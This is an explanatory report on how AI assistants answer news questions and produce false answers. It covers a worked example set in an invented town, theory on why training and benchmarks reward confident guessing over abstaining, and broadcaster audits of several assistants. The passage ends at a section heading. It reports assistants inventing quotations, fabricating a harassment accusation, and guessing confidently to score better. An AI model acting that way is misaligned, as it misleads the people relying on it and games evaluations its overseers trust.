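# Hallucinated news and reliance on AI assistants for information

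## How an AI assistant answers a question about the news

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product that answers questions in conversation using a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Well-known examples are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI). Most can search the web before they answer. Many people now ask them about the news, and some of the answers are fluent, plausible and false. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when the model generated it without support from any source it used. Hallucinated news is a hallucination about current or recent public events.

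The effect of an assistant's errors on public knowledge depends on how often they occur, how much people rely on its answers, and what people would have read or heard instead. Reliance means believing an answer or acting on it without checking, and it is appropriate only to the extent that the answer is right. Newspapers and neighbours also make mistakes, so an assistant with a known error rate could leave a person better or worse informed than the source it replaced.

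OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in total in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, repeated that figure with its October results, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These totals include people who use the products for any purpose, such as homework or writing computer code.

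### One question, step by step

In this invented example, the council of Velmouth votes on a Tuesday evening to close the Eastgate Bridge to cars for eighteen months. An hour later, the *Velmouth Courier* reports the vote and quotes the council's engineer, who told the meeting that the steel "has perhaps five winters left". On Wednesday morning, a resident asks an AI assistant how long the bridge will stay shut.

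The developer trained the model behind the assistant months before the *Courier*'s report appeared, so the model contains no trace of it. The developer first adjusted the model until it predicted a huge collection of text well, then adjusted it further using people's ratings of its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) points out that the first stage rewards likely wording and the second rewards answers that raters prefer, so neither rewards truth as such. Raters can mark down a false answer if they notice the error. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The model does have material about Velmouth from before that date, say a 2024 report that the council had rejected an earlier plan to close the bridge.

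The model that answers a question depends partly on whether the user pays. Rijo reports that Google offers Gemini 4 Argon only to paying consumers and that free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October 2026. Two people who ask the same app the same question may therefore be using different models.

Next, the assistant either searches the web or answers from training alone. Some products search every time, while in others the model generates a search request when the question seems to need one. This step can greatly affect accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial systems in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. All six had training cutoffs before the test began. In its comparison of the two settings, accuracy was 89 to 97% with search on and 51 to 61%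 with search off.

That lower figure is still surprisingly high, since blind guessing among five options would score 20%. Part of the difference comes from background knowledge, because some questions asked for old facts that a new story had brought up (one asked when a Turkish district had separated from its neighbour). The rest presumably comes from skill at picking the most likely version of events, which would also make a wrong guess hard to spot.

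If the assistant does search, it turns the resident's question into a query, perhaps "Eastgate Bridge Velmouth closure", and a search engine returns a few pages or extracts. The system adds these to the model's input, alongside the question, before the model answers. This process is called retrieval.

The search results depend on the wording of the query, the ranking, and which publishers allow the company's crawlers. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, every question came from a BBC story. Grok 4 cited BBC articles in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other five systems cited them in 0.2% or fewer. One of the three, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, still answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so the facts were usually available elsewhere. In Velmouth they might not be, because if the *Courier* blocks the crawler,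 the only remaining sources could be a residents' forum and an angry blog. A subject like this, with few reliable pages and search results dominated by unreliable ones, is called a data void.

The model then generates the answer piece by piece. At each point, the likely continuation depends on the question, the retrieved pages and what the model learned in training. This process does not ensure that any given sentence matches a retrieved page. When it works well, the resident reads that the bridge will close to cars for eighteen months, according to the *Courier*. The assistant can also give a non-response, declining to answer or saying that it does not know, which is probably the best result if the search found only the blog.

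The assistant adds citations last, usually as links beside or beneath the text. A link tells the resident where to check the answer but doesn't prove that the answer is right. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but still came fifth of six systems in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between how often they cited pages and how accurate they were was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. With only six systems, the correlation would have had to reach almost 0.9 to be significant, so the test was unlikely to detect a moderate link.

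### Five ways to get the bridge wrong

The wrong answers in this table are all invented, like the town.

| Kind of error | Definition | What the assistant tells the resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | A plausible false statement that the model generates and that no source it used supports | The council acted after a lorry crash in January. (There was no crash, and no page mentions one.) |
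| Repeated falsehood | A false claim that the assistant took from a source instead of inventing it | The bridge will never reopen to cars. (The angry blog claims this.) |
| Stale answer | An answer that was once true but that events have overtaken | The bridge will stay open, because the council has rejected a closure. (This was so in 2024.) |
| Misattribution | Crediting a claim or quotation to an outlet or person that did not make it | The mayor said the steel "has perhaps five winters left". (The engineer said it.) |
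| Source divergence | A correct fact from a source about something slightly different | The closure will last six weeks. (That is the closure of the footpath under the bridge.) |

The model adds the lorry crash while writing its answer. If the retrieved pages give no reason for the vote, a sentence about a crash is a likely continuation, because crashes are a common reason for closing bridges. The resident can also prompt a hallucination by asking a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue, such as why the council voted to demolish the bridge. An answer that gives a reason follows more naturally from that question than one that corrects the premise.

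When an assistant searches the web, the pages it retrieves may include a blog that makes a false claim. If the model summarises the blog accurately, the error comes from the choice of source. A false claim can also be in the model's training text and appear in an answer when the assistant does not search.

An answer can also be out of date whether or not the model searches. If it doesn't search, it may have only the 2024 report to go on. If it does, the top result may be the *Courier*'s preview from Tuesday morning, which correctly reported that the council had yet to decide.

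Misattribution happens when the model attaches the wrong name to a claim or the system attaches the wrong link. It often occurs alongside other errors. Li and colleagues describe a real case in which ChatGPT falsely listed an American law professor among scholars who had sexually harassed someone. It hallucinated the accusation and misattributed it to the *Washington Post*, citing a report that does not exist.

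Source divergence, a term from Suzgun and colleagues, is the least familiar of the five. One of their questions was based on a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. English-language maritime reports give 10 to 12%, and the search returned those first, so the assistant answered 10 to 12%. The researchers concede that such answers would often be defensible as general knowledge. The seriousness of the error depends on what the person wanted to know. It matters little to a reader curious about Indian shipping, but a Velmouth commuter who expects the road to reopen in six weeks has been badly misled.

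Most of the errors in that test began before the model started writing. Of 1,497 wrong answers, the researchers attributed 38.8% to a failure to retrieve sufficient information and 32.7% to source divergence. These shares are rough, because three language models did the sorting and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the cases. The label "retrieval failure" also doesn't cover what the model wrote in place of the missing page. If the assistant fails to retrieve the *Courier*'s report and invents a lorry crash instead, the failed retrieval has led to a hallucination.

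### Should a copied error count as a hallucination?

An AI assistant might wrongly tell a resident that a bridge will close for twelve months. The model may have made up the number, copied a blogger's mistake, or found an early proposal that the council later changed. In each case, the resident reads the same confident sentence and plans for the wrong length of closure.

This is a good argument for a wide definition, and Li and colleagues use a very wide one. They count confident output as hallucination if it is fabricated, subtly inaccurate, oversimplified or biased. Their taxonomy includes misattribution, flattery and a false impression of consensus. It also includes statements that conflict with established facts, a category that, read literally, covers an error copied word for word from a web page. They are writing about regulation, where what reaches the person matters more than which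 component failed.

Researchers who test AI systems often define hallucination by whether the sources support a statement rather than by whether it is true. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) defines it as producing "plausible but unsupported statements". The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies) up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States, and one of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence. This definition is practical because a grader who has the documents can apply it without finding out what is true.

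The drawback is that the check counts a true statement as hallucinated if no document supports it, and passes a false statement if the model copied it accurately from a document. Much of what Hagar and colleagues found fell between these two cases. One answer turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Another described an article as written for a general audience, which may have been true, though the article didn't say so. The Velmouth equivalent would be an assistant that leaves out the engineer and states as fact that the steel has five winters left.

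Suzgun and colleagues also don't count copied material as hallucination. They write that source divergence is "not hallucination in the conventional sense", because the model has answered faithfully from a real page.

Although this disagreement is partly about wording, the definition changes the measured hallucination rate, so rates under different definitions cannot be compared. It also affects the remedy, because a model that never invented anything would still repeat the blog's error if the search kept returning the blog. This report therefore uses the narrow meaning: a hallucination is both false and unsupported by any source the model used, while an error copied from a source is a repeated falsehood. To apply this definition strictly, a grader has to know both the truth and which pages the system retrieved. Assistants show some links at best, so many studies can establish that an answer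 was wrong but not whether it was a hallucination or a repeated falsehood.

### Answers that people did not ask for

The resident in Velmouth chose to consult an assistant, but a neighbour who types "eastgate bridge" into Google may get an AI-written answer above the links without wanting one. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes these summaries, called AI Overviews, as giving key information about a topic or question together with links. Users cannot turn them off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. After searching, they can only choose a filter that shows plain text links.

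An AI summary can go wrong in all the ways an assistant can, but readers come to it differently, and this matters for measuring reliance. A person who has never opened a chatbot may sincerely say in a survey that they do not use AI for news, even if they read an AI summary about the bridge that morning. They may also trust the summary as much as they trusted the old list of links, although the links still appear below it and make checking easier.

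The two products are becoming harder to separate. In July 2026, Google's chief executive said on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into a single experience, and that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users. Someone can now start with a summary they did not request and continue into a conversation, two habits that older studies could treat as separate.

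### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method traces the answer about the bridge from the model to what people in Velmouth end up believing. Theory helps explain why models state falsehoods and how an error rate and a level of trust combine. In audits, people or models grade a sample of answers to estimate how often assistants get the news wrong and in what ways. Automated tests on same-day news examine answers less closely but cover thousands of questions with known answers, so researchers can use them to compare systems, languages and days. Other testers start from false claims already in circulation and count how often an assistant repeats them.

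Studying the people who read the answers requires separate research. Surveys show who uses assistants for news and who says they trust them. Researchers can check those replies against records of searches, visits and clicks, which show whether people went on to the original source. They need experiments that randomly assign people to an assistant or to something else to find out whether an answer changed anyone's mind, and whether the person ended up knowing more or less than they otherwise would have. Case reports trace a single false answer to the people it reached, which can prove that false answers reach people in this way but not how many do.

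## Theory: why models state falsehoods, and how error and trust combine

A language model whose training ended before the Velmouth council voted can still produce a confident sentence about the vote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why training produces such sentences even when every training document is true, and why later rounds of training have not eliminated them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

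### How true text can produce false statements

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model that has learned only to predict text. A base model could avoid falsehoods by reciting its training documents word for word or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people write, and both strategies would predict it poorly.

To show what good prediction costs, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine an exam made up of statements. Half come from real text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. The task is to label each statement valid or false. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every possible text: label the statement valid if its probability is above some threshold, and false if not. If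 the threshold is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, then for any base model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| err | The share of the model's output that is false |
| err_iiv | The share of exam statements that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| V, E | The number of plausible valid texts and the number of plausible falsehoods |
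| δ | The gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing |

The model can fail the exam in two ways, and each one implies at least twice as much false output. A falsehood that the model rates above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the exam, because falsehoods fill half the exam and all E of them are equally likely. The model generates that falsehood with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the exam.

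Suppose the true statements that the model rates below the threshold make up 30% of real writing, and so 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of 1/E or less, so together they make up very little of the model's output, at most V/E, and the rest of that 30% is false.

The remaining term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold texts up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training pushes the model toward such improvements.

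The bound is low for spelling and grammar, because a good model can learn the pattern and label nearly every example correctly. Birthdays have no such pattern. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the V/E term is about half a percentage point. If the training text gives no clue to a date, the model's error rate on the exam can approach one half, and the bound then approaches 100% false output.

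### Facts that appear once, and facts that never appear

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked the error rate to facts that occur only once in the training text. The 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

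The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts a model has seen only once is an estimate of how often it will encounter a fact it has never seen.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections:

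err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies), and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points, so the bound is much weaker for small datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly sr, so the bound is close to the best possible.

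In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mention notes of town meetings as a likely source of facts that appear only once in the training text. The Velmouth council's 2024 decision to reject a closure could be one such fact. The new vote happened after the training cutoff, so it does not appear at all. The theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so it does not strictly apply to questions about later events. But a model that has had no chance to learn a fact is in a worse position than one that has had a single chance. If twenty closure lengths were equally plausible, a guess would be right 5% of the time.

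Real news is less arbitrary than that, so an informed guess can do much better, as the no-search scores in the test by Suzgun and colleagues suggest.

*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming calibration, for the part of a model's output that goes beyond its training data. If only one in a thousand of the unseen candidate statements is true, and nothing in the training data indicates which, then there is at least a 90% probability that at least 99% of this output is false. Without search, anything a model states about the vote is output of this kind, and so is anything it adds when a search misses the *Courier*'s report.

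### Why guessing survives later training

Hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests reward guessing.

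Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right about the bridge. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1−t) points for an error, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 version). The same guess, with a 10% chance of being right, then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. A guess held with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above t.

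Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still place such a reply below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
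| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong, in percentage points | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. Under instructions that gave credit only for correct answers, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. It then got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% wrong. So the earlier difference in false answers came mostly from how readily each model guessed, and very little from how much each one knew.

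In a further experiment, the researchers added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model generated two answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. When each question stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for an error, the safeguard raised all four scores. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than the zero a system would get by never answering.

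### Objections and later work

The bounds apply to base models, which hardly anyone asks about the news. The training that turns a base model into an assistant deliberately disturbs its calibration, so we can't use a singleton rate of 20% to predict anything definite about ChatGPT's error rate.

The once-only account does not explain why models became notorious for inventing references, because books and articles usually appear many times in training text, in reference lists, on web pages and in CVs. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to a second cause, which is that neural networks store such titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy, and a model could still garble a widely covered news story.

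The mathematics of the incentive argument is sound, but its link to what companies do is weaker. The experiments show that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not how far developers chase those scores, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though this cautious model scored lower. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. This happened while most leaderboards still used right-or-wrong grading, so the incentive probably slows progress more than it prevents it.

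Like benchmarks, the human ratings used in later training reward confidence, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. Changing the leaderboards would not change that preference.

Some researchers reward models for abstaining during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Moderate credit cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The tests included mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, which is rarely possible with breaking news. *I-CALM* (2026) instead states the payoffs in the prompt, without further training. A model that abstains more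 under such a prompt may still not be following the stated threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes for open models.

Penalizing guesses would also do little to stop models from repeating falsehoods from their sources, because a model can copy a blog's false claim with high confidence. And users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A commuter choosing a route might welcome an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while someone about to accuse the mayor of lying needs far more certainty.

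### Counting false beliefs

Error rate, reliance and the replaced source combine roughly like this:

false beliefs added = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers believed and not checked − false beliefs that the replaced source would have caused

The figures below are invented, and they leave out the final subtraction for now.

| System | Questions | Answered wrongly | Wrong answers believed | False beliefs |
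| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate, less trusted | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| More accurate, more trusted | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| The same, with twice the use | 2,000 | 5% | 90% | 90 |

The more accurate assistant causes fewer false beliefs per question, but more in total if people use it twice as much. Suppose the *Courier* and the neighbours would have left 30 false beliefs for every 1,000 questions. Then the less accurate assistant adds 80 − 30 = 50, and the more accurate one adds 45 − 30 = 15. If use of the more accurate assistant doubles, the number it adds depends on what people would otherwise have done with the extra questions. If they would have taken them to the old sources, it adds 90 − 60 = 30. If they would not have looked into them at all, it adds 90 − 30 = 60.

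That last group also gains true beliefs. If people believe right and wrong answers at the same rate, the more accurate assistant at double use produces 1,710 true beliefs alongside its 90 false ones. The less accurate one produces 320 true and 80 false, because its wary users also reject 480 correct answers. Counting only false beliefs would rank the two assistants almost equally, which seems wrong, and would give a perfect score to an assistant that never answered anything.

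The count also weights all errors equally. A wrong reopening date may delay a commuter by twenty minutes, while a false report that a polling station has closed may keep someone from voting.

It also does not show whether the errors are correlated. If 80 residents each hold a different false belief, their neighbours can correct most of these beliefs, but if the same assistant has told all 80 that the bridge will never reopen, they will tend to confirm one another's mistake. A newspaper's mistake also reaches many readers at once, but other people can see it and the paper can print a correction, whereas an assistant gives its answer in a private conversation.

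*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who learn from one another and from an AI system that pools their beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of conditions. This is a concern for news, where people want an assistant to update quickly. However, the result is about a system that trains on people's current beliefs, which is different from an assistant reading new reporting.

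### When people stop checking

In the table, trust rises as errors fall. The danger is that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, and then miss the failures that remain. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators call this automation complacency.

Li and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. They argue that efforts to raise accuracy can increase blind trust and weaken the checks that would catch the remaining errors, which they call the "accuracy paradox." Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much trust rises. They do not oppose improving accuracy.

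The paradox has a limit because trust cannot exceed 100%. A system that is wrong 20% of the time and believed 40% of the time causes 80 false beliefs per 1,000 questions, so any system with an error rate under 8% causes fewer, even if people believe everything it says. Below that rate, false beliefs can increase only if people use the assistant more or use it in place of a better source. The paradox can go further when the first system was so bad that hardly anyone believed it.

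Not checking can also be sensible. Suppose a reader gets 1,000 answers, a check takes one minute and catches every error, and a false belief wastes ten minutes of the reader's time. Checking saves time when more than 10% of answers are wrong. At an error rate of 12%, a sensible reader checks every answer, spends 1,000 minutes and ends up with no false beliefs. At 8%, the same reader checks nothing, loses 800 minutes to mistakes and ends up with 80 false beliefs. The lower error rate saves the reader 200 minutes but leaves them less well informed. If the reader passes some of the 80 falsehoods on to neighbours, part of the harm falls on other people.

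Actual readers don't know the error rate. They have to estimate it from the mistakes they notice, and a fluent falsehood is easy to miss. The statistical theory also suggests that models do best on facts that many documents repeat. A person who comes to trust an assistant after a hundred good answers about capitals, recipes and famous films may carry that trust over to a question about last night's council meeting, where it is least deserved. Experiments on belief can measure how strongly people do this.

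### When the shared stock of knowledge shrinks

Beyond the effects of individual answers, some researchers worry about what happens over years as people use assistants and stop consulting, or contributing to, the original sources.

Peterson called one version of this "knowledge collapse", which *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the mechanism as a loop: models produce text close to the centre of what they learned, people who rely on them mostly see such text, and what those people write becomes training text for the next models. This narrowing can happen without any false statements. Residents might all know the same three correct facts about the bridge while nobody knows what else the engineer said, and the accounting above would not count this as harm.

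Text written by people can also feed the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve pages they wrote themselves, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI writing would not flag the article, though its substance came from the model. The paper acknowledges that journalists used to copy from the top Google results, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

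*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed economic version. In its model, people need general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation. The effort of learning produces both. Someone who reads the *Courier* to plan a drive to work also learns how the council spends money, and may later explain it to others. AI supplies only knowledge of a person's own situation, such as which route to take. People who get this from AI put less effort into learning, so they add less to the general knowledge everyone shares.

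The stock, X, is the precision of general knowledge, meaning one divided by the remaining uncertainty. It changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new learning) + Σ²

Σ² is the uncertainty added each period because the world changes. If Σ² = 0.05 and the stock of general knowledge, X, is 4, then new learning of 1 keeps the stock at 4, since 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If learning falls to 0.5, the stock drops to about 3.7. In this model, general knowledge makes personal knowledge more useful, so a smaller stock also lowers the reward for effort, and the next generation learns even less.

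The outcome depends on how sharply people's effort responds to rewards. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4%, the community can permanently lose its general knowledge. In that case, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge may avoid the loss, but above a certain level of AI accuracy no community does. If people respond less sharply, general knowledge doesn't disappear, though more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock. Under a mild technical condition, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare.

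In this model, accurate AI advice causes the damage. There are no hallucinations, and no trust is misplaced, because people know how accurate the advice is and combine it sensibly with what they already know. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the policy implication as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Applied to news, that would mean deliberately giving people worse answers to keep them reading, which would need very strong evidence to justify.

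The paper does not estimate where any real field stands relative to the threshold of four. It cites suggestive evidence from studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but neither finding measures the sensitivity of effort that the model requires.

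The result also depends heavily on several other assumptions, including that personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and, in the basic version, that AI adds nothing to the general stock. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second assumption and find that AI-generated knowledge leaves some of the general stock in place even after a collapse, provided it can't fully replace human learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is conditional, and unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep people learning regardless of the immediate reward.

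Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that generations never overlap, so it leaves out older people who go on learning and teaching. The objection is a strong one, because if even a small group's effort never falls to zero, the stock in the equation above can't reach zero either, although it could still settle at a low level. In news, reporters are such a group for as long as someone pays them. The danger to the *Courier* is then less that residents lose the will to learn than that they stop visiting, subscribing and seeing its advertisements. The model includes none of these.

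Other models include the errors that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), the quality of AI falls as people use it more, partly because models train on AI-written text and partly because fewer people can spot mistakes unaided. The paper assumes this decline rather than deriving it, and so far AI use and accuracy have risen together. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), distortions spread between people and then into the next round of training, where they can eventually cancel an early gain in accuracy. Knowledge degrades faster when each round contains a smaller share of original data.

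*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) starts from Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but copied knowledge goes out of date when the world keeps changing, and in equilibrium a population with copiers does no better on average than one without them. The paper adds language models that copy from people and from each other. The paradox applies well to news, since an outdated answer about the bridge is a copy that nobody has updated, and reporters still have to attend the council meeting to get new information.

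*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) includes content producers, who change what they publish in response to AI. But it assumes that consumers know how reliable the AI is, and it leaves to future work the case where they can check its answers at a cost. How well people know the AI's reliability and whether they check its answers determine how many wrong answers they end up believing.

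## Audits in which people or models grade the answers

We need to know how often an assistant's answers are wrong before we can work out how many false beliefs it adds. Auditors estimate this by asking several assistants a set of news questions and having people, or another language model, grade the replies. Their published failure rates range from 0% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

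### Broadcasters grade the answers

In December 2024 the BBC gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity (a search product built around AI answers) access to its website. It asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists, "all experts in the question topics" (quoted in Owen, 2025), graded the answers. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* reports that the BBC asked each assistant about 100 news stories and that the journalists graded 362 answers.

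*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025), published in February 2025, reports that journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the assistants' answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

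The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used a common set of 30 core questions based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and some added questions about local stories. 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

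The journalists graded accuracy (with a separate question on direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had attributed its own slant to the broadcaster. They rated each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that "could materially mislead the reader".

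By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

An answer could get every fact right and still count toward the 45% because it lacked a link, so the figure is not an error rate. The distinction between significant issues and factual errors matters most for Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers.

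| Share of answers with a significant issue | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out the separate grade for quotations | 14% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Quotations (among answers that contain any) | 20% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Context | 13% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had the worst overall score but the best score for factual accuracy. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, which the EBU automatically counted as a significant sourcing issue. In 54% it made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini complied in words only. Graders may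 also have missed some of Gemini's factual errors because they had no source to check them against.

### What the errors looked like

Some of the errors were serious. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations, attributed to a trade union and the city council, that the BBC's grader could not find anywhere.

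When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science fiction films. But two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini rejected a true premise, which is the reverse of falling for a false-premise question.

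Other failures would do less damage. The question "Is Türkiye in the EU?" has a one-word answer, yet 18% of the replies had a significant issue other than sourcing. Graders recorded, for example, that Perplexity had reworded a European Parliament statement inside quotation marks. A reader could learn from such an answer that Türkiye is outside the EU but get a false idea of what the Parliament said.

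Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes from day to day, and assistants often combined articles from different days. A test with more questions about breaking news would therefore probably have produced a higher overall rate of significant issues.

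The broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance, which excluded most stories that were still developing. They also chose questions about topics that most of them had covered, and the broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. So the assistants rarely faced a data void like the one in Velmouth.

### How strict were the graders?

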